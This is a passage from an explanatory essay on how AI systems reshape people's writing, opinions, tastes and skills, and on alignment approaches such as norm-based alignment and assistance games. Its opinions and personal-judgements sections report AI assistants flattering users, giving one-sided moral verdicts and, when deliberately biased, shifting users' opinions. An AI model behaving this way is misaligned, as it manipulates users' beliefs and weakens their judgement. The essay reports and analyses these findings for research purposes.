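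Most of the Indian writers ignored these first suggestions, but the assistant still affected how they wrote. Without it, they described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali or cooking biryani in the Malabar style, whereas with it they described Diwali as a time of lights, sweets and family gatherings, and biryani as having "rich flavors and spices". A program trained to tell Indian from American writers was correct about 91% of the time when they wrote without AI suggestions and 84% when they wrote with them. For the emails, which mentioned no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

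Agarwal and colleagues also measured how similar the two groups' essays were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning and style. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 when both groups had them. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than the reverse, but both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). The statistical tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than reported.

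The assistant had supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays, so it is not surprising that the essays sounded like the assistant. Nobody asked the participants to write again without it, so the results don't show whether their own style had changed. This may not matter much to a reader, because an email in the assistant's style reads the same either way.

### Ideas

In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some people had access to AI when writing a short story. Readers rated these stories more highly, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories were also more alike, as Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) note in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. Each writer saw only their own improved story and had no reason to object, and only someone who read many of the stories would notice the loss of variety.

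The writers may have accepted ordinary ideas because they had no reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan tested this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) with two experiments, one where 200 people wrote short stories and one where 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half the participants could use a chatbot as they liked. The researchers offered some people bonuses for good technique and others for being among the most original.

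Most people who had the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft, and the drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes. On measures of meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final versions. In 19 of 28 comparisons, people who used AI still produced more uniform writing than people who worked alone.

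The originality bonus made the AI-assisted camera pitches more varied on six of seven measures but somewhat reduced their technical quality. The bonus had no statistically significant effect on the stories. It did not make AI-assisted writing as varied as unaided writing in either experiment. People who wanted to be original still consulted the chatbot but copied less of its text. The chatbot supplied 87% of the wording in the typical camera pitch when the bonus was for quality, and 67% when it was for originality.

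These results count against the idea that AI makes everybody's writing alike regardless of what they are trying to do. They are less reassuring about everyday writing, where few people get a bonus for originality. People with more experience of AI also copied more of its text, so familiarity may not protect them. Jo and Raghavan did not test whether people's stories were more alike when they later wrote without AI.

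### Opinions

Opinions on public questions are close to preferences, since somebody who wants to abolish the death penalty prefers one law to another. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied whether a writing assistant could change such opinions. They asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant biased towards one answer. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely to agree with the assistant in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the opinion it promoted.

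*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in total. The questions covered topics including the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions. In a survey after the task, participants' answers had moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise that its suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

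Half a point is an eighth of the scale, whereas ten days of a reordered feed on X moved people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But the feed experiment measured a different attitude, and the people who wrote with the assistant took their survey straight after writing, when any effect was probably strongest. The researchers also biased the assistant on purpose, so we can't tell from the writing experiments how far ordinary assistants push people, or in which direction.

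Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not stop their opinions from shifting, Scientific American reports. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more effect than reading a ready-made argument. Part of the explanation may be that people persuade themselves by writing the view in their own paragraph, much as people in the choice-blindness studies came to prefer faces they had never chosen. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text.

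### Judgements about one's own life

People also ask chatbots about their own lives, where a change of view can affect what they do. The clearest evidence so far comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who found that sycophantic replies hardened people's positions in personal conflicts. The effect also appeared among participants who discussed real conflicts rather than invented ones. But the researchers measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and those who felt entirely in the right then may still have apologised later.

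*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers used automated methods to find conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. In some, Claude gave a firm moral verdict on someone after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote an entire personal message, which the user seemed to send unchanged. Records of ordinary use like these show how often such conversations happen, but not how they affect people.

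Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations and were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. At one in 1,000, a service with a million conversations a day would have 1,000 such cases daily. The researchers called what they measured "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did or believed afterwards. Users rated these conversations more favourably than others, which matches Cheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred the sycophantic replies. Users might also have given higher ratings because some of the conversations helped them.

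### Biases that people and machines pass back and forth

When a system learns from people and people then learn from the system, a small bias can grow. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group was more sad or more happy. People initially had a slight tendency to answer "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency.

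New participants first judged 150 groups of faces on their own, and their judgements were close to balanced apart from a small early bias. They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and 0.3% of the time when it matched.

If, out of 100 groups of faces, the algorithm labels 20 "sad" that a person thought happy, and five "happy" that the person thought sad, a person who gives way a third of the time ends up with five more "sad" answers. This is ordinary deference, and it would stop if the algorithm were removed. However, Glickman and Sharot found that the answers people gave before seeing the algorithm's also became more biased as the task went on, because they had begun to see the faces more as the algorithm classified them.

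The task suits an experiment because the researchers know how sad the faces are, but few people care how they classify a dozen strangers' faces. A firm opinion about a friend is probably harder to change. The experiment also covered only a single session, in which the algorithm did not learn from the people it had influenced. Researchers have had to use models to study what might happen if people and the algorithm kept learning from each other.

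### Tastes that follow the outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a company that trains the next version of its AI on the outputs its users pick as favourites. As they use the AI, the users' tastes drift towards whatever it produces. This resembles the retraining loop of performative prediction, except that people's preferences change as well as their behaviour.

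The model represents an image x by a list of features, φ(x), and users' taste by a list of weights, w. The appeal of an image is r(x) = w·φ(x), calculated in the same way as engagement in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 model. If users choose from a large number of images at a time, the share of image x in the AI's next set of outputs is

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η)p_ref(x) + ηp_t(x)e^{τr(x)}/Z.

Here η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks, and p_ref gives the share of each image in the remaining, outside data. The number τ sets how strongly appeal affects what people pick, and Z makes the shares of the picks add up to 1. Tastes then change according to

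w_{t+1} = (1 − β)w_t + β × (average features of the new outputs),

where a higher β means faster drift.

Suppose the AI draws only aeroplanes and cats, and the company uses no outside data. Users slightly prefer cats (weight 0.55) to aeroplanes (0.45), but 90% of the first images show aeroplanes. The table uses τ = 5 and β = 0.1.

| Round | Aeroplanes if tastes are fixed | Aeroplanes if tastes drift | Users' weight on aeroplanes if tastes drift |
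|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 55% | 92% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 42% | 97% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 31% | 99% | 0.67 |

With fixed tastes, users keep picking cats a little more often than chance, so cats gradually come to dominate the AI's drawings. If tastes drift, users see so many aeroplanes that they prefer them by the second round. They then pick aeroplanes more often, the next version of the AI draws more of them, and users' tastes shift further towards them. In the end the AI draws almost nothing but aeroplanes. A company that checked its users' current preferences would conclude that it was giving them what they wanted.

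One item can take over even if users' tastes don't drift, because a small advantage multiplies each round. Drift matters because it can change which item wins, and users then come to want the winner. Wei and colleagues proved that, when users' picks are the only training data, any item with distinct features can take over if it starts with a large enough share and tastes are already close enough to it. When they trained a real image generator on the picks of simulated users who wanted aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of its images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users wanted cats, cats took over instead.

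Enough outside data prevents this, because it puts the other items back at every round. If 90% of the training data in the example came from outside and was half aeroplanes and half cats, the share of aeroplanes could never go above 55% after the first round, and it would settle at 50% wherever it had started. Wei and colleagues proved that a large enough proportion of outside data always leads to a single stable outcome. Their proof's condition is extremely strict, since with τ at 5, users' picks could make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data. In their experiment, however, the image generator stayed balanced when users' picks made up 10%.

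A single stable outcome may not be one users would have chosen. Their original tastes have no effect on it, because those tastes also drift towards whatever the outside data keeps supplying. If four-fifths of the outside images in the example showed aeroplanes, the AI would settle at about 82% aeroplanes, and the users who once preferred cats would come to give aeroplanes a weight of 0.82. Wei and colleagues describe the choice of outside data as a way to steer the system, for instance to protect rare kinds of content, but the same choice would also steer the users.

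All of this assumes that tastes change according to the second equation. Nobody has measured whether real tastes do, and the users in the experiments were simulated. The writing experiments give some reason to expect people to move towards an AI's output, but they lasted for one session. The history of "delve" suggests that people can also move away from it, by avoiding what they have seen too often.

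### Skills that fade without practice

People may also keep using a machine because they can no longer manage without it. Frigerio and colleagues mention randomised experiments in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading comprehension, but could make them do worse once the help was gone. Because these experiments measured short-term effects, Frigerio and colleagues built a model to explore what might happen if unused skills kept fading.

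In the model, a person working alone earns an amount proportional to their skill, which rises with practice and falls when they rely on AI. A person using AI earns b − cx, where b is the basic benefit of using AI, x is the fraction of people using it and c is the penalty for producing work that resembles everybody else's. For example, b could be 0.6 and c could be 0.25, with skill ranging from 0 to 1 and earnings from working alone equal to skill.

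| | Skill | Earned by working alone | Earned by using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has been using AI | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Everybody has long been using AI | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Both situations are stable because anyone who switched would immediately earn less. Everybody would be better off in the first, but people in the second cannot return to it without earning almost nothing while they practise. In a version where a few people switch at random, widespread use begins when b rises above about 0.93 and ends only when b falls below about 0.33, so making AI slightly less attractive would not undo its spread.

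The simple version of Frigerio and colleagues' model makes the extreme assumption that users of AI lose all their skill. It also bases the value of working alone on the population's average skill, although people who never stopped practising would still be good at it. When Frigerio and colleagues instead track individuals who seldom switch between working alone and using AI, the population is less likely to get stuck, but it can split into skilled people who work alone and unskilled people who depend on AI. They also find that more varied AI outputs can make widespread use harder to reverse. If everybody's AI-assisted stories sound alike, an author has a reason to write without AI, and more varied AI stories would remove that reason.

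### Institutions that no longer need people

The worker in this model has lost a skill but is still paid for her work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI did most work better and more cheaply than people. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part.

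Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mostly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced most workers, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence as customers unless there was large-scale redistribution. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

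This can happen without any AI disobeying people. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Companies that profit from the change can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to resist through politics. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from a severe one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They think the process could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

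A common objection is that people with obedient and very capable AI systems would foresee their loss of influence. A voter could ask her assistant whether a proposed law would weaken her influence, and owners of AI companies could tell their systems to protect human interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors. This reply is more convincing for a single company than for a government, which can impose the same rules on all its companies. But governments compete with each other too, and an assistant's advice is little use to someone who no longer has the power to act on it.

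Institutions also look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and disabled people. That may be because these people vote and have working relatives, in which case they would become less secure if nobody's work were needed. Countries that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, and they differ widely. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several other oil states pay for their citizens' comfort without giving them much say in government.

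The argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, not just some jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put labour's share of the American economy close to 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do those too. If they are right, labour's stable share in the past is little reason to expect the same under AI, because people could then still move to work that machines couldn't do.

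## When is adapting to a machine a loss?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected to the invention of writing because people who relied on it would stop exercising their memories. The king was probably right. Few people can now recite an epic, and hardly anyone minds, although people who never had such a memory are poor judges of what they are missing. Clocks also changed people. Factory workers learned to eat at noon whether or not they were hungry, and many people now get hungry at noon. Schools deliberately change what children want. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit, and they consider influence on people's preferences natural and unavoidable.

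Anyone who objects to the influence of feeds and chatbots therefore has to explain how it differs from the influence of writing, clocks and schools. The difference might lie in the origin of a preference, whether the person endorses it, the process that changed it, or the range of things the person can still do and choose afterwards.

### Wanting only what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not make him worse off. But he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster called the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference. On his account, people form such preferences by fitting their wants to the available options,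 without noticing that they are doing so.

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had been deprived for so long that they no longer complained. His best-known evidence is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* that 45.6% of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows tended to be in particularly poor health, but doctors assigned on the basis of complaints would have gone mostly to the men.

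Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in a desert area of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about health. They then protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A viewer who stops wanting lectures because his video service never offers any has lost far less than these women, but the fact that he doesn't complain is equally poor evidence that he has lost nothing.

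However, many adaptive preferences are harmless. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off. She herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man may have given up dreaming of basketball stardom. Like the fox, they dropped a wish because they could not fulfil it. In her view, the malnourished women are different because they had come to accept the lack of something everybody has a right to. An objection to a preference based on its origin therefore also needs a theory of what people are entitled to.

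The philosopher Serene Khader builds such a theory into her definition. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, she counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we think they would not have formed it in better ones.

This invites the charge of paternalism, because somebody has to decide what flourishing is. Nussbaum notes that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right. Khader (2017), in *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory*, describes a related complaint, that Western feminists see other women only as victims or "dupes of patriarchy". Nussbaum replies that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's wish for freedom itself, so a government that never questions what people already want may serve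 democracy badly. She also wants governments to guarantee opportunities and leave people free to decline them. This answers the charge well for water pipes, which nobody has to use, but less completely for the government programme, which also set out to change how the women saw their own lives.

Outsiders can also misjudge what people want. Khader warns that they may mistake a lack of options for a psychological problem, overlook a trade-off that somebody is making, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A woman may stay with a violent husband only because she has nowhere else to go. *Adaptive Preferences* reports a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that she had adapted her attitudes, but they tended to see those attitudes as rational and free.

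It is also unclear how common adaptation is. LibreTexts cites Tania Burchardt's finding that past deprivation strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in full-time education. Some may have adapted their ambitions, while others may have come from families that needed another wage. The same page quotes David Clark, who studied the question in poorer countries and found only limited support for the adaptation argument. A critic should be at least as careful before concluding that a happy viewer of celebrity gossip has adapted, since less is at stake and the viewer may simply like gossip.

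### Whose approval counts?

Letting people judge their own changes would avoid much of the paternalism, but their judgement can depend on whether they make it before or after the change. The women in the Indian village had no complaint before the programme, and afterwards they would not have gone back. If people had to approve of a change both before and after it, much of schooling would fail the test, because few young children want to learn fractions. If only the earlier judgement counted, the test would rule out learning to want something one had once disliked. People's intuitions about Alice's takeaway and Derek's poetry do not consistently favour the earlier or the later judgement.

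Kanwal and Tran propose allowing a system to influence somebody only if that person, judging by the preferences they end up with, would not much regret how things had gone. But a system could meet this condition by changing the person until they approved, and the more thorough the influence, the better the result would look. Kanwal and Tran also want to restrict manipulation directly.

Some philosophers look instead at whether people approve of their own wants on reflection. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's counterexample to this view. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. On reflection she approves of obedience, but that approval came from her upbringing, and her reluctance to wash the dishes seems more her own.

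A person's later approval of a change is weak evidence that it was good, because successful influence would produce approval even if the change were bad. Later regret is stronger evidence that the change was bad. Someone who still watches a feed every night but wishes he had never started has reached that judgement despite the feed's influence.

Asking people in advance which ways of changing their preferences they would accept, rather than which results, avoids part of the problem. Franklin and colleagues call people's wishes about how their preferences form "preference-change preferences". Someone can agree to read the other side's arguments without knowing whether they will convince him. If they do, he will have agreed beforehand to the way he changed his mind, though not to his new opinion.

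### Reasons a person can inspect

Elster accepted some of the ways people fit their wants to their circumstances. An injured runner might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, but he struggled to say exactly how it differs from the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

According to Colburn, the difference is whether the influence on a preference is covert. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only as long as they don't know that it does. The fox could not sincerely go on believing the grapes are sour if it knew it believed this only because it can't reach them, whereas the swimmer can say exactly why she took up swimming and still enjoy it. Colburn does not object to unconscious influences in general, and accepts, for example, that people get sleepy at bedtime without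 deciding to.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. If they hear about the trick, some may find they have good reasons to want ice cream anyway, while others may disown the craving. Either way, the hidden advertisement no longer explains a preference they sincerely hold.

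We might therefore test a preference by telling the person how it arose and seeing whether it survives. But a preference that survives may still be the result of improper influence. Warning people that writing assistants were biased did not stop the assistants from shifting their opinions. A gambler may know that a slot machine's designers timed its payouts to keep him playing, and still go on playing. Colburn's condition is also narrow, because it covers only influences that must be hidden to work. He argues that people need to be free of covert influence to decide for themselves, and leaves open whether they need anything more.

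In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes what a good process might look like. She asks how anyone can have a reason to acquire a value they do not yet hold. A student in a classical music class, for example, cannot yet hear what is good about a symphony. The student may motivate herself with a good grade or some chocolate, but she knows that these are not the point of listening. She is also acting for the sake of something she expects to understand better later. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value the person cannot yet fully see.

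When the student began, she could not fully know the taste she would acquire, so her approval of it then was bound to be incomplete. But she takes part in the change and can notice her progress, for instance when she first recognises a returning theme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise mention people who practise an art to appreciate it better.

Aspiration can still lead people to bad values. A recruit to a cult may work just as sincerely at learning to see what the other members see. Callard explains how people can help create their own values, but their effort does not guarantee that the values are worth having.

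### Options that stay open

People can be mistaken about their reasons for adapting, so it matters whether they can still change course. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger argue that technology increasingly trains people to behave like simple machines. One of their examples is the online contract, which people accept without reading because reading it would take far longer than it is worth. Each click on "I agree" is sensible and does little harm, but after thousands of them people click automatically. Frischmann and Selinger want people to be free to switch systems off and to live in surroundings that determine their behaviour less closely.

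They also reverse the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. They look for situations where an observer could not tell a person from a machine, and treat these as a warning. This helps to spot automatic behaviour, but such behaviour is not always a loss. Someone who types without thinking about the keys can concentrate on what to write.

In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that a machine can pass the Turing test either by becoming cleverer or because the person judging it lowers their standards. He thinks people lower their standards for machines all the time, for example when teachers prepare pupils for standardised tests so that the pupils will look good to an algorithm. Similarly, someone who gets used to calling 400 online contacts "friends" comes to expect less of friendship, which makes the website's picture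 of his social life more accurate. Lanier's examples suggest how people can close the gap between themselves and a machine by changing themselves, but they are observations, and he does not measure how often this happens.

Whether a person still comes across alternatives, and how hard it would be for them to leave, is a better guide to how much they have lost than the number of options they have left. That number can mislead because nearly every serious commitment rules something out, as it does for a pianist who gives up a great deal to practise for six hours a day, and because a feed may offer millions of videos to someone who rarely comes across anything else.

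### A tutor and a feed

Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl rates an hour of mathematics 2 out of 10, and a man gives the same rating to an hour of angry political videos. She starts using an AI tutor, and he starts using a video feed. Both systems choose what to show next based on how the person responded to the last item. After a year, she rates mathematics 8 out of 10, he gives the videos the same rating, and both are glad to have discovered the activity.

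A system that used only the ratings could not distinguish these cases, just as it could not distinguish Diana's exercise from Bob's conspiracy theories. Yet most people would think that the tutor had helped the girl and the feed had harmed the man.

| Criterion | The pupil and the tutor | The viewer and the feed | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The system produced the taste | The system produced the taste | Only with a theory of what is good for people |
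| Endorsement | She approves afterwards | He approves afterwards | Not unless somebody asked them beforehand |
| Process | She can check a proof herself | He cannot see what the feed left out | Usually |
| Range | She can do more, with or without the tutor | He sees less of anything else | Often, but it depends on how they use the systems |

Neither person resembles the fox, since neither gave up something that was out of reach. The claim that mathematics contributes to a good life and outrage does not is a judgement about the tastes themselves, whatever their origin. It also has exceptions, because discontent can be justified. The women in the Indian village became much more discontented after the government programme, with good reason. If the man's feed had alerted him to a real injustice, his anger might be a gain.

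Asking people in advance whether they would accept a change would help a little. Many people who dislike mathematics would not mind coming to enjoy it, and probably few would agree to spend a year becoming angrier. But a sulky thirteen-year-old might well refuse to be changed into someone who enjoys mathematics, and a future campaigner might accept the year of growing anger.

The two systems differ more clearly in how they changed people. If the girl learns that the tutor kept giving her problems only just within her reach, until she discovered that she could solve them and wanted to know why the methods worked, she can still enjoy mathematics and has no new reason to doubt a proof. The man would probably say that he watches because the other side has become dangerous. If he then learns that the feed picked the most infuriating remarks out of many thousands because they kept people watching,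 he has a reason to doubt that the clips are typical, even though each may be genuine.

This difference comes from how the systems work, so a tutor that relied on points and daily streaks could fail the test. It might leave the girl with a taste for points, which would be a case of value capture. A feed that chose representative reports and included replies from the other side could pass the test. It might still make the man angry, but for reasons he could examine.

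Adapting to the tutor also tends to leave a person with more options than adapting to the feed. The girl can use her mathematics in physics or carpentry, and she keeps it if she cancels the tutor. The man may find his feed harder to leave if, like some users of X, he has followed activists through it. But the girl might have dropped the violin and her friends for mathematics, and the man might have joined a political party and met people he would never otherwise have known.

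The number of users also matters. If ten million pupils learned from the same tutor, each might benefit while their methods became more alike, as happened with the AI-assisted stories.

### Norms instead of preferences

Judging the tutor and the feed required knowing how they worked and what people could do after using them, and no rating contains that information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude more generally that preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. They accept that a system could sometimes aim for what a person would want if they were better informed. This works when people's preferences change because they learn something. But when preferences drift, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones, so this approach can't determine which to follow.

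They propose that developers align each system with the norms of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant would not assume it knows what somebody wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer. It would let people's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them, and would refuse to harm others on a user's behalf.

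Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this when they train chatbots on human feedback. Raters usually judge how well an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than saying what they want for themselves. On this view, their choices are evidence about the standard the system should meet.

The proposal explains why the tutor is easier to judge than the feed. People have argued about good teaching for centuries, and most would agree that pupils should learn to manage without a teacher. There is no similar agreement about what makes a good feed. A newspaper editor, a librarian, an entertainer and an advertiser would each give a different answer.

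But roles can also cause the problem. Friedman's obedient wife was trying to meet a norm about what a good wife does. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a worker at an Indian brick kiln, who did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work, because she saw that as the way things were. A system that followed the accepted norms of either woman's role would have helped to keep her subordinate.

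Because many social norms are oppressive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people whom a system affects to negotiate its norms on fair terms and revise them as society changes. If people cannot negotiate, developers could follow norms that those people would hypothetically agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think it would be easier to agree on a few norms than on a single ranking of everybody's outcomes. They are probably right, but somebody still has to decide who takes part, or guess what the absent parties would have accepted.

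Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that negotiation burdens communities with explaining their values, and that the result may depend on whether they have the institutions to do it. Li also notes that nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient, while doctors may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital system that averaged their judgements could suit neither group.

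The people who negotiate may also have spent years with the systems they are judging. If they grew up with assistants that always took their side, they might sincerely agree that a good assistant does this.

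## How could systems be built to follow people rather than reshape them?

Researchers have proposed remedies for three problems: the system doesn't know what a person wants, the person changes, and the system changes the person. A remedy for one often does nothing about the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Assistants that stay uncertain

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, and revises these probabilities as the person acts, speaks or corrects it. This is a mathematical version of Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier researchers called such games "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Most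 of them studied toy worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones, while *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with roughly 10^400 possible goals.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant only watches the person, but in an assistance game the person can also choose actions that teach the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals then depends on the person's whole policy. If a viewer opens the lectures page only when he wants a lecture, opening it shows that he wants one, but if he opens pages at random it doesn't.

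Suppose the viewer asks an assistant to put on something good. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that he wants a lecture and a 40% chance that he wants clips. The right choice is worth 10 to him and the wrong one 2, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. If the assistant plays a lecture without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If it asks and he answers correctly, the value is 10 − 1 = 9. Asking is better if the reduction is less than (1 − p)(10 − 2), where p is the probability of the more likely option. Here, that threshold is 3.2.

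If the viewer can correct a wrong choice, he still gets 10, minus the effort of correcting the assistant in the 40% of cases where it guesses wrong.

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% sure, no correction possible | 6.8 | 9 |
| 60% sure, a correction costs 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 60% sure, a correction costs 2 | 9.2 | 9 |
| 95% sure, no correction possible | 9.6 | 9 |

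Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this kind of comparison. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify the question. Many earlier systems asked the question that would most reduce their uncertainty, but that question doesn't help if every answer leads to the same action.

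On a set of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model, and did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played all the users, so the results don't show how much the method would help people.

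Uncertainty can also give a system a reason to let people stop it, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others showed in 2017 with a game about an off switch. For example, an assistant might be considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the assistant waits for approval, and the user can tell which case it is, the expected value is 6, because the user blocks the bad action. If the user judges wrongly a fraction e of the time, the expected value falls to 6 − 10e, so waiting is still better as long as e is below 40%. An assistant that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

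### When the assistant misunderstands the person

All these gains depend on the assistant's model of the person. If it assigns a 95% probability to the viewer wanting a lecture when the true chance is 60%, it will play one without asking. It expects a value of 9.6, but the viewer gets 6.8 on average. If it assigns zero probability to what the viewer actually wants, no answer can raise that probability, because updating only multiplies the existing value.

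The assistant can also trust the viewer's answers too much. If he says what he wants only 70% of the time, perhaps because lectures sound better than clips, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6, which is less than the 6.8 from guessing. An assistant that assumed he always answered correctly would still ask.

Theoretical work often assumes that these difficulties do not arise. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, both players know the assistant's starting probabilities, whereas real users rarely know what an assistant assumes about them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) provides efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant to follow so that both learn a nearly optimal joint strategy. But people do not follow prescribed algorithms, and a person who did would be adapting to the machine.

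*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) reports a small test with real people. Ten people each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without one, and their average score was 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 without. The assistants had trained with artificial partners, and they were worse at working out the task from people than from those partners. An assistant with a wrong model of people may therefore still help, but less, at least in a simple game.

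When an assistant serves several people, they may try to mislead it. If a family's assistant picks the film with the highest total score, a child can get her way by exaggerating how much she hates the alternatives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a game in which people have to show their preferences by making choices that affect their own rewards. Misleading the assistant then means accepting something they like less, which gives them a reason to be honest.

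### Asking again, and asking after reflection

Better questions also help with opaque preferences. If someone has a ranking and each answer fits it 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will fit it about 94% of the time. But tiredness or wording can push all five answers the same way, so a developer should spread the questions over several days and vary their wording.

People may also need time to think. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced information. The participants discuss it in moderated groups, question experts and then take the survey again. This method could have shown whether the people in the kidney study who came to use fewer features had decided that some should not count or were just tired. Someone who can explain such a decision after a discussion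 has probably thought about it.

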